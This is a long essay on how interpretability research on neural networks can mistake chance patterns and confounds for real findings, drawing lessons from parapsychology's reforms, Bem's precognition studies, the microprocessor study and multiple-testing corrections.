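# Guarding interpretability research against false patterns: lessons from parapsychology's reforms

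## What interpretability researchers claim, and why they could be mistaken

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the insides of trained neural networks to learn how they compute their answers. Engineers design the training procedure, but training produces the network's billions of numerical settings, and nobody can read those settings like a program. Researchers therefore look for parts that a person can understand. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one task together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers hope to use such findings to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their mechanisms, and predict how they will act in situations nobody has tried.

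All of this depends on the explanations being true. People easily find meaning, even where there is none, and interpretability consists largely of people (and lately language models) finding meaning in very large tables of numbers. Parapsychologists, who run experiments on alleged psychic powers, have faced the same danger since the nineteenth century. They adopted several safeguards against it, such as hiding the right answer from whoever judges the result, often before mainstream psychologists did. Interpretability researchers could borrow these safeguards.

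### Apophenia

Apophenia, as used here, is seeing a meaningful pattern in data that do not contain it. The term comes from the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad's 1958 study of how schizophrenic delusions begin. In his account, as summarised in *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, the patient first feels a tense expectation, sure that something is going on but unable to say what. Then the meaning arrives as a revelation, an "Aha" experience, and the tension lifts. Conrad called this apophany. According to Slate (2014), the Swiss psychologist Peter Brugger brought the term into English in a 2001 book chapter and applied it to a general weakness of human cognition.

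Apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random data, is harder to correct for than ordinary statistical error. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level knows beforehand that about one test in twenty will report an effect when none exists, and can correct for it. Apophenia has no known rate. It also leaves the observer convinced, and a convinced observer tends to read the next batch of data in light of the insight and stop looking for ways to be wrong. *A manifesto for reproducible science* warns that the combination of apophenia, confirmation bias and hindsight bias easily leads scientists to false conclusions.

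Psychologists can measure a mild form of illusory pattern perception by counting false alarms, when someone reports a pattern in pure noise. Müller and Hartmann (2023) did this with 723 people in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*. People with stronger paranormal beliefs gave more false alarms, but the link was small compared with other sources of variation, so the problem isn't limited to believers.

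### "This latent represents legal language"

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it holds a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers for every token, called the token's activations. A single entry in this vector is called a neuron, and many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in a small language model, for example, was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

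If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right]$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $D$ is its direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its summary of the paper *Towards Monosemanticity* that it split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features,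 including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language.

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on contracts, statutes and court judgments, and concludes that it represents legal language. Training produced a direction without a label, since the loss function has no term for law or any other meaning. The researcher chose the label after reading the passages on which the latent was most active. A latent for formal prose in general, or for the word "shall", might well have been most active on the same passages.

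The sentence also combines several claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four of them: that the SAE recovered a structure that was really there, that the description predicts when the latent is active, that the network uses the direction in its own computation, and that the latent is useful for some task, such as steering the model's output. Any of these claims can be true when another is false.

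Nobody can read the top passages for thousands of latents, so researchers have automated the naming. One language model is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a description. A second model is given only the description and predicts the latent's activity on other text. The auto-interpretability score measures how well it does this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the common versions. In simulation, the second model predicts the activation token by token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. In detection, it sorts whole passages into active and inactive, and a score of 0.5 means chance. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marks fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared these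 three scores with human ratings and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This agreement is moderate, and it concerns only the second of the four claims, because a description can predict a latent's activity perfectly even if the network makes no use of the latent.

To build a probe, the researcher first chooses a concept, such as legal language, then labels a few thousand passages as legal or not and trains a simple classifier on the network's activations $h$. One such classifier is $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the passage is legal and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier does well on new passages, the activations contain information about legal language, but the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's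 statistics, lists inferring that a network computes something because we can decode it as one of four basic ways explanations fail.

### "These heads together pick the indirect object"

The best-known circuit claim comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, components that move information between token positions. If a sentence starts with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues it with "Mary". One could get this answer by finding the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads in seven groups implement roughly this procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining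 name to the output.

The evidence comes mostly from variants of activation patching. In its basic form the experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, where the answer is "Mary", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a twin sentence in which Mary does the giving, so that the answer is "John".
3. Run the twin again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved in step 1.
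4. Measure how far the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary", then repeat for the next head.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. On unaltered sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.56 in favour of the right name. They then replaced one head's output at a time with values from sentences about three unrelated people, letting the change reach the model's output only through that head's direct path. Three heads near the end of the network stood out because replacing any one of them shrank the gap sharply. In a follow-up test, these heads copied names in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

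Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe because researchers change the network and observe the effect, but the results are easy to misread. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying activations from the working run into the altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, gives the rule that if a patch from the working run changes nothing, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This rule fails when two components have to work together, since restoring only one does nothing even though both matter. The necessity test can also mislead. GPT-2 small contains backup name movers that take over when researchers disable the regular ones,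 so a head the network normally relies on can look unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues were careful to test whether their circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, contains every component the model uses, and contains nothing superfluous. They reported that it did better than a naive circuit but failed the hardest of the tests.

### Parapsychology

Parapsychologists test for psi, which Rao and Palmer, in *The anomaly called psi* (1987), define as the apparent ability to receive information shielded from the senses (extrasensory perception, or ESP) or to influence the world without bodily action (psychokinesis). Many of the experiments are guessing games with a known chance rate. In the card tests that J. B. Rhine ran at Duke University in the 1930s, a subject guessed each card as an experimenter went through a shuffled pack of 25, with five cards for each of five symbols. Chance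 gives five hits on average. In the later ganzfeld experiments, a "receiver" in mild sensory deprivation tries to pick up an image from a distant "sender" and then to identify it in a small set, usually of four, where chance gives a hit rate of 25 per cent. Parapsychologists treat a hit rate reliably above chance as evidence of psi, but most scientists do not, and no psi effect is generally accepted.

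Parapsychologists have had to worry about method since the field's early days, when the Society for Psychical Research was founded in 1882. They define psi as whatever remains after the experimenter has ruled out every ordinary way of getting the answer, so any ordinary way that is missed can look like psi. A subject might see a card's reflection in the experimenter's glasses, exploit a badly shuffled pack, or cheat, and a hopeful assistant might write down the wrong symbol. Critics checked the famous experiments for such faults and found many, including fraud. Parapsychologists also had no accepted theory of how large the effect should be or when it should disappear, so they had to rely almost entirely on sound procedure to tell a discovery from a mistake.

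### Why interpretability is exposed

Interpretability researchers have some advantages over Rhine. Nobody doubts that networks compute something, and researchers can run as many experiments on a network as they like. But the conditions for apophenia are all present, starting with the size of the search. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the production model Claude 3 Sonnet. If only one meaningless feature in ten thousand looked meaningful, an SAE of that size could contain 3,400 of them, more than enough to supply a paper with striking examples.

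Researchers can also analyse the same network in many ways. *A manifesto for reproducible science* notes that a high-dimensional dataset may allow hundreds or thousands of reasonable analyses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric, or the method for altering the input, could lead to a different interpretation. Auto-interpretability scores also depend heavily on such choices. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explaining model and the wording of the description, and compared the resulting spread with the differences between SAE designs. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten best latents on one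 draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another draw from the same corpus. The latents that a researcher presents as "most interpretable" after a single run may therefore owe their rank mostly to luck.

Very often, researchers ultimately keep or reject an explanation based on whether it makes sense to a person. This is a weak test because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* documents, several standard methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

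Other parts of machine learning can get away with loose statistics because benchmarks expose the mistakes. An image classifier can be scored against its rivals on how many photographs it labels correctly, and a coding agent on whether it fixes the bug, whatever its designers believe about it. No comparable score shows whether researchers understand the inside of a network. Those who bring over the habits of benchmark-driven work therefore lose the check that made those habits safe, and have to build their own safeguards.

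Practical success is an imperfect test of whether an interpretation is true because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues observe, a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account of its role in the computation is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, which is a reasonable standard for engineering.

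### A chip with a known answer

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that people understand completely, which brain researchers normally cannot do. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors accurately enough to boot real games in simulation. Jonas and Kording analysed the chip as neuroscientists would a brain, treating three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

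Jonas and Kording first simulated lesions by jamming one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming stopped every game for 1,560 transistors, made no difference for 1,565, and stopped exactly one game for 186. Those 186 could be mistaken for transistors dedicated to a single game, such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement small general operations, such as parts of an adder, and are not specific to any game. Next they tested whether transistors were tuned to brightness, as visual neurons can be. Some were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it.

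A method for inferring which regions of the chip influence which others got some links right. But when the chip was running the game Pitfall, the method missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, on the registers, the chip's small internal stores. The researchers also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, a procedure somewhat like an SAE. Some of the components matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal. The researchers chose six components after trying different numbers by hand, because six gave the most interpretable results.

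A student of electrical engineering would instead describe the chip as a hierarchy. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit operate on the contents of registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy, but their results were mostly not flukes. The simulation is deterministic, so anyone who repeats the lesions will get the same 186 transistors. The mistake would be in how the results are interpreted, and collecting more data would not correct it.

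How far this carries over to neural networks seems to depend on the method. Jonas and Kording note that their lesions would have meant more if they had controlled the code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers have that kind of control over a network's inputs, as in the twin sentences about Mary and John, so a careful patching experiment is probably safer than a lesion. But a label such as "legal language", based on the passages that most activate a latent, looks much more like the tuning curves.

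Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists should first try their methods on known systems. The same idea is the best reply to the complaint that interpretability has no objective measure of success. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right one. On this test, an automated circuit finder called ACDC clearly beat an older technique, subnetwork probing, but did not differ significantly from a refined form of edge attribution patching.

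Researchers cannot be sure which algorithm a network learned through ordinary training. They can know the answer if they force an algorithm into the network, but the resulting circuit may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. *InterpBench* argues only that a method that cannot find the right circuits in its test networks will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art model. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method with a perfect record on all 86 networks could still mislabel a latent in a model trained in the ordinary way.

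## The argument that parapsychology is a control group for science

In a drug trial, some patients recover no matter what they take, so doctors give a placebo to a second group, the control group, and credit the drug only with the difference in recovery rates between the two groups. Some writers think parapsychology can serve as a control group for science, because parapsychologists use ordinary scientific methods to study something that probably does not exist.

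Allan Crossman argued that parapsychology is a control group for science in a short essay, *Parapsychology*, which opens with a remark by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Parapsychologists often protest that they follow the standard rules of science and that other scientists ignore their results anyway. Yudkowsky was willing to believe them, and concluded that the rules must be weak enough for a field to "sustain itself in the complete absence of any subject matter". Scott Alexander expanded the argument in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*, a 2014 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He pointed out that setting up such a control group on purpose would be a nightmare, since it would mean convincing scientists around the world of something false and then paying them to study it for decades without discovering that it was false.

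The argument has three premises:

1. Psi does not exist, so every positive finding about it is false.
2. Parapsychologists follow the same rules as other scientists, and follow them about as well.
3. They keep getting positive findings.

If all three are true, the rules let false findings through, and the rate of positive findings in parapsychology gives an idea of how often. Crossman concluded that scientists should tighten their procedures until parapsychologists using them would rarely get positive results.

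### Bem's nine experiments

The main evidence for the third premise came from mainstream psychology. In 2011 Daryl Bem, an established social psychologist at Cornell University, published *Feeling the Future* in one of his field's top journals. *Feeling the Future* reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Bem tested well-known psychological effects with the order of events reversed, so that participants responded before the computer had chosen the stimulus meant to influence them.

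In Experiment 1, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen, 36 times each, and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture's side only after they clicked. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1 per cent of the time, which is fewer than 50 extra hits in 1,560 trials. Luck would produce a score at least that high in about one such experiment in a hundred (p = .01). On the other pictures they scored 49.8 per cent.

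Experiments 8 and 9 tested memory. Students saw 48 words and typed in as many as they could remember. A computer then picked 24 of the 48 at random for them to practise. The students had recalled more of the words they later practised than of the others.

Eight of the nine experiments reached statistical significance. The average effect size (d), the average departure from chance divided by the spread between participants, was 0.22. Bem also took care over randomness, whereas psychologists usually use whatever random numbers their software provides. To check whether patterns in the computer's random numbers happened to match people's guessing habits, he simulated Experiment 1 three times with random numbers in place of students. The hit rates were between 49.5 and 50.4 per cent.

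Few psychologists came to believe in precognition as a result, but many began to doubt other findings obtained in the same way.

### How chance could have produced them

In *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (Replication Index, 2018), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed Bem's raw data. He first ruled out luck, because by his count nine of Bem's ten reported tests were significant, and the odds against this happening by chance are about 53 billion to one. It also seemed implausible that Bem had hidden whole failed experiments, because without a real effect he would have needed roughly 180 experiments to get nine successes. That would have taken some 18,000 participants and, at $5 each, $90,000 of his own money.

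Schimmack then split each dataset by the order in which people had taken part. Eight of the ten tests were significant among the first 50 participants, but none were among participants 51 to 100 (Experiment 9 had stopped at 50). A real effect should not fade like this, but the pattern makes sense if Bem dropped experiments that began badly and continued those that began well, keeping their early data.

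A little arithmetic shows how much this helps. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the standardised results for the first and second 50 participants. The result for all 100 is

$$z = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level, the kind Bem used, requires $z$ to exceed about 1.645. Suppose an experiment starts luckily, with $z_1 = 2$. The second half then needs to reach only 0.33, and pure chance manages that about 37 per cent of the time. The researcher sees an effect that survived a doubling of the sample, when most of it came from the decision to continue.

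Bem more or less confirmed that he worked this way. In a 2017 interview that Replication Index quotes, he said of an experiment that "if it just wasn't going anywhere, I would abandon it" and restart with changes. He had not kept close track of the ones he discarded. He defended this by saying that he needed pilot tests to settle the procedure, and that he froze it before the formal experiments began. Nobody can check this without a record of the abandoned starts, but of the two accounts, only Schimmack's explains the fading effect.

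### Replications and a meta-analysis

Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, tried to repeat Experiment 9, which had the largest effect of the nine and was among those Bem had expected to be easiest to replicate. They preregistered their plans before collecting data, and each of three British laboratories tested 50 people with a barely altered version of Bem's software. In Bem's experiment, the experimenter who decided what students meant by misspelt words could see whether each word was one of the practised ones. Ritchie and colleagues fixed this flaw by using raters who did not know. None of the three laboratories found an effect, and the combined result (n = 150, p = .83) was slightly in the opposite direction to Bem's. If the effect had been as large as Bem reported, they would almost certainly have detected it.

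Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, ran seven more experiments on Bem's memory effect with 3,289 people, most of them online, and also failed to replicate it. When they pooled all the replication attempts, the average effect size was 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016), which had circulated in draft since 2014, then pooled every related experiment the team could find, 90 in all, from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The average effect was only 0.09, but the probability of getting it by chance was about one in eight billion. Without Bem's own experiments, the replications still averaged 0.06. The team calculated that the average would become trivial only if the collection were missing 544 experiments with almost no effect. Alexander had listed ten reforms meant to prevent false results, and he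 found that the paper satisfied eight of them.

Most of the argument since has been about missing studies. One way to correct for them, the precision-effect test, uses the fact that small studies reach significance only when they find large effects. If journals and authors favour significant results, the small studies on record will therefore show larger effects than the big ones. The analyst fits a line

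$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, SE_i$$

where $d_i$ is the effect in study $i$ and $SE_i$ its standard error, which shrinks as the study grows. The intercept $\beta_0$ estimates what an infinitely large study would find. Lakens (2015), who reviewed the draft, got 0.008, with a margin of error that included zero. Bem and colleagues report nearly the same figure in the published version, but set it beside three other corrections that leave between 0.05 and 0.08.

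Statistics alone probably won't settle which correction is right, so it helps to look at which studies the collection includes. Wagenmakers (2014), in *Bem is Back*, noted that believers had run almost all the experiments from before 2011. He listed 17 later ones and could see no effect in them, although Bem and colleagues, with a longer list, still found an effect of 0.05. Alexander was amused that the draft counted a 2004 study as an exact replication of a 2011 paper. Bem had been handing out his materials for years before the 2011 paper, so the date is possible, but the 2004 team had described its study as an adaptation using spider pictures.

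The tiny p-value rules out luck only if the set of experiments was honest and complete, which can't be judged from the p-value. Wagenmakers wrote that he had never seen a preregistered experiment of the kind he recommends support psi.

### What if psi is real?

Proponents have a better case than most outsiders assume. Franklin, Baumgart and Schooler (2014), in *Future directions in precognition research*, point to controlled experiments going back to the 1930s. One earlier meta-analysis covered 309 precognition experiments by 62 investigators and found a small but highly significant excess of hits. Small effects can be real and important, as with aspirin's effect on heart attack risk. Bem and colleagues add that scientists have often established a phenomenon long before they could explain it, as when doctors used aspirin for pain for decades without knowing why it worked.

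They also attribute the failed replications to the type of experiment. Experiments that called for quick, intuitive responses had an average effect of 0.11, while the slower ones, mostly on memory, averaged 0.03, which was not significant. Ritchie and Galak had both chosen to replicate the memory experiments. But the team drew this distinction after seeing the results, and it contradicts Bem's 2011 prediction that the memory experiments would be easy to replicate.

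Rabeyron (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, argues in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* that if minds can act directly on the world, then an experimenter's mind can act on the experiment, and ordinary methods cannot test psi at all. This would explain any other set of results as well as it explains the failures.

None of this makes psi likely, but the control-group argument is circular in one respect. If the standard methods of science are faulty, they cannot show that psi is false, so the first premise needs other support. Some comes from physics, which has no known way for a picture to influence a guess made before the computer chose the picture. More comes from comparing strict experiments with lax ones. This comparison is not circular, because it uses more reliable methods to check less reliable ones. The preregistered tests of Bem's memory effect, for example, did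 not find it.

People still disagree about how improbable psi was to begin with. Among the readers who commented on Crossman's essay, one started at about 5 per cent and another put the odds at many billions to one against. Wagenmakers and his colleagues had once used $10^{20}$ to one. Bem and colleagues replied that their data favoured psi over chance by a factor of about $10^9$, which should bring those odds down to $10^{11}$ to one. Alexander thought both sides were confused, because chance is not psi's only rival. The comparison that matters is between psi and a flaw that the experiments share:

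$$\frac{P(\text{psi} \mid D)}{P(\text{flaw} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{psi})}{P(D \mid \text{flaw})} \times \frac{P(\text{psi})}{P(\text{flaw})}$$

If psi and the flaw make the data $D$ equally likely, the first factor on the right is 1, and another ninety experiments of the same kind would not change the odds. A commenter on Crossman's essay gave an example. Repeating a card-guessing experiment can rule out luck, but distinguishing psi from an experimenter whose face gives away the cards requires a different experiment.

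Parapsychology can show how much error science's methods let through only if the first premise is true and psi does not exist, but a weaker form of the argument does not need that premise. Rabeyron argues that either psi exists, or hundreds of researchers over a century were frauds or fooled themselves while using the most reliable tools science has. Anyone who rejects psi has to accept the second option, and should then worry about those tools.

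### Are parapsychologists like other scientists?

Another commenter objected that parapsychologists make a poor control group because they have to prove that their subject exists, while biologists do not have to prove that life exists. A climate scientist who stops believing a theory about the climate can keep studying the climate, but a parapsychologist who stops believing in psi may have to change careers. One would therefore expect parapsychologists to be unusually keen on positive results, and their field to attract people who already believe in psi.

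The objection is weaker for specific claims. Whether a given compound slows tumours can be as open a question as whether people can guess cards, and a scientist may have staked years of work on the answer. The objection is also weak in Bem's case, because he used the ordinary methods of his field. Even Greg Francis, who thinks the results are too good to be true, said the study met the current standards of experimental psychology. Wagenmakers says it was common practice to present results in the most favourable light, as Bem did.

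Parapsychologists may in some ways be stricter than other scientists. Their professional association has encouraged the publication of null results since 1976, and Alexander was ashamed to find that they had a registry for planned experiments when his own field seemed to lag behind. If they are stricter, their error rate underestimates the rate in other fields, though it overestimates that rate if they are more biased.

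This matters for anyone who wants a number. Suppose that a share $q$ of the hypotheses in some field are true, that researchers detect a true one with probability $w$, and that a false one still yields a positive finding with probability $f$. Then the share of positive findings that are false is

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + qw}$$

A real control group would let us measure $f$. In the 90-experiment collection, 17 results (19 per cent) were significant, whereas honest testing of a non-existent effect should give about 5 per cent. If, for illustration, $q = 0.25$ and $w = 0.8$, raising $f$ from 0.05 to 0.19 raises the share of false findings from 16 to 42 per cent. But the 19 per cent comes from experiments that happened to reach Bem's team, and no one knows what the figure would be in a field with other habits. When a reader pressed Alexander on this, he agreed that parapsychology would not work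 as a literal control group. He meant the phrase as a metaphor, in which the mistakes of the best parapsychologists point to what other scientists should fix.

### Gelman and Kekecs on a field that may be empty

The psychologist Zoltan Kekecs invited the statistician Andrew Gelman to help design a large, preregistered replication of Bem's Experiment 1 that both believers and sceptics would agree to in advance. Gelman published their exchange in *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project*. He thought that no amount of preregistration could make up for poor measurement and the lack of a theory. He also thought psi was a bad model for the rest of psychology, because it is one of the few things psychologists study whose true effect could be exactly zero. Standing in a "power pose" for two minutes, for example, will surely have some effect on a person, but psychologists argue about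 whether the effect is the same for different people on different days.

Kekecs wanted to study psi for exactly this reason. In most fields, a run of positive results might reflect real effects, however small, which hides the bias. If psi does not exist, all the positive results come from bias, and researchers can study that bias "in its purest form". The project went ahead without Gelman and found no evidence of psi.

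Kekecs seems right that a field with no real effects is a good place to test safeguards, but Gelman is right that passing this test does not prepare researchers for the more common mistake of finding a real effect and misunderstanding it.

### Applying the argument to neural networks

The first premise fails for interpretability as a whole. A model that correctly completes the sentence about Mary and John must contain some mechanism for doing so, so the field has something real to study. But researchers publish claims about particular latents and circuits, and any one of these could be as false as a claim of telepathy. An SAE with millions of latents is like a field with millions of hypotheses, an unknown share of which are true.

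Gelman's objection applies more strongly to interpretability than to psychology. Nearly every part of a network has some effect on the output, and a latent that is active on contracts will also be active on other things, so a test against zero is easy to pass. Showing that the description "legal language" predicts a latent's activity better than chance means little if "formal prose" predicts it just as well.

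Interpretability researchers also differ from parapsychologists in their habits and incentives, so they can't use the 19 per cent to estimate their own error rate. They can instead build the control group that Alexander thought impractical, by running a method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the results give a direct estimate of $f$ for that method.

Interpretability researchers' other great advantage is that they can rerun a network on the same input, replace the output of a single attention head, and share the model with a critic who doubts the result. Bem could not test the same student twice in the same state, or change one thing in her mind while leaving the rest alone. Being able to repeat, control and share experiments this way should make disputes like the one over Bem's work much shorter. But an exact rerun reproduces any mistake in the interpretation,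 as with the lesions on the game chip, and only new inputs or a different kind of experiment can expose it.

Quick experiments also make it easier for researchers to fool themselves. Schimmack doubted that Bem had run 180 experiments and hidden the failures, because that would have taken 18,000 participants. An interpretability researcher can try 180 combinations of latent, prompt and metric in an afternoon, and may in good faith remember only the ones that looked promising.

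## Two kinds of false finding: chance patterns and real signals with the wrong cause

A researcher who tests 180 combinations of latent, prompt and metric at the 5 per cent level should expect about nine significant results even if no effect is real. Most of the nine will not be significant when retested on new text. The finding that 186 transistors seemed dedicated to a single video game would replicate, because the effect is real and the mistake is in the explanation.

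To separate the two errors, write the measured effect as

$$\hat\theta = \theta + b + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the effect that the researcher claims, $b$ is the contribution of other real causes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which shrinks as the number of observations $n$ grows. Suppose the claim is false, so $\theta$ is zero. If the result came from $\varepsilon$, it is a chance pattern. If it came from $b$, it is a confound. Fresh data bring a new $\varepsilon$, but $b$ stays the same until someone changes the procedure.

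### How luck produces findings

Suppose a researcher tests each of an SAE's 73,728 latents for a difference between legal and other text. If none has any real link to legal language, a threshold of $p < 0.05$ still gives $73{,}728 \times 0.05$, or about 3,690 hits. The best twenty would have p-values of roughly 0.0003 or less, and the researcher could present only those in a paper.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

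$$\frac{0.05}{73{,}728} \approx 6.8 \times 10^{-7}$$

With this threshold, the chance of any false hit in the SAE is at most 5 per cent, but the researcher misses most modest effects. A latent whose true effect is three standard errors from zero would pass the ordinary test about 85 per cent of the time, but the corrected one only about 2 per cent of the time.

Someone exploring a large SAE can usually live with a few false hits, as long as they are a small share of the total. The false-discovery rate is the expected share of false hits among all the hits. To keep it below a chosen level $q$, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

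$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and accepts the first $k$. If the researcher sets $q = 0.1$ and ends up accepting 2,000 latents, the cutoff is $2{,}000 \times 0.1 / 73{,}728$, or about 0.0027. Luck alone would put about 200 of the 73,728 p-values below that, which is 10 per cent of the 2,000. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of dependence. Latents often overlap in what they respond to, so a careful researcher would check that it applies.

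Both corrections need an accurate count of the tests, which selective reporting and optional stopping can hide. In selective reporting, a researcher tests twenty latents and publishes only one, with a p-value of 0.03, so readers don't know they should multiply it by twenty. In optional stopping, which probably helped Bem, a researcher checks the result after every batch of data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Each check counts as another test, so five checks give her about a 14 per cent chance of a false hit, and with no limit on checks she is certain to get one eventually.

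Flexible analysis is harder to notice. Four decisions with three reasonable options each (which corpus, which metric, which layer, how to alter the input) allow 81 analyses of the same question. These analyses overlap, so the risk of a false positive is lower than with 81 separate tests, but it can still be far above 5 per cent. A researcher who looks at the data before choosing the options that seem sensible may run only one analysis and truthfully report a single test, although different data would have led her to a different one.

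### A dead salmon and seventy teams

Brain-imaging researchers encountered these problems publicly. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel separately. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a standard analysis of the time found voxels in the fish that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis did not correct for the number of voxels tested, and adding that correction is enough to fix the error.

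Even after researchers correct for the number of voxels, their results can still depend on how they chose to analyse the data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same brain-imaging dataset and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and they reached different conclusions about several of the hypotheses. Each team could correct for the tests inside its own analysis, but not for the analyses that the other 69 had chosen. A reader of only one team's paper would have seen no sign that the conclusions depended on which team analysed the data.

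### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did something similar for circuits, but ran all the analyses themselves instead of using separate teams. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using edge attribution patching and its variants. These methods use gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output, which is much faster than patching them all. The researcher then averages each connection's score over a dataset and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

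To compare two circuits with sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap was 0.561, which means two circuits of 20 connections would share about 14. When they generated new sentences of the same type, or paraphrased the prompts, the overlap was about 0.8. New sentences may have changed the circuit less than resampling did partly because drawing with repeats leaves out more than a third of the original examples, so those searches had fewer distinct sentences to work with.

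Changing the settings altered the circuits more. One task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one it had mentioned. For this task, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. When Méloux and colleagues took the median score instead of the sum and changed the values they patched in, they got a circuit of 10 connections. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so there was no reason to prefer either on accuracy.

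More data would help with some of this, but it wouldn't settle whether to use the median or the sum. When the team measured the effects in GPT-2 small exactly, without the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across sentences was often close to half its mean. Averaging over 400 sentences would reduce that uncertainty to about 2.5 per cent of the mean. With the shortcut, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A larger sample can overcome that too, although connections near the cutoff will still be included in some samples and not in others.

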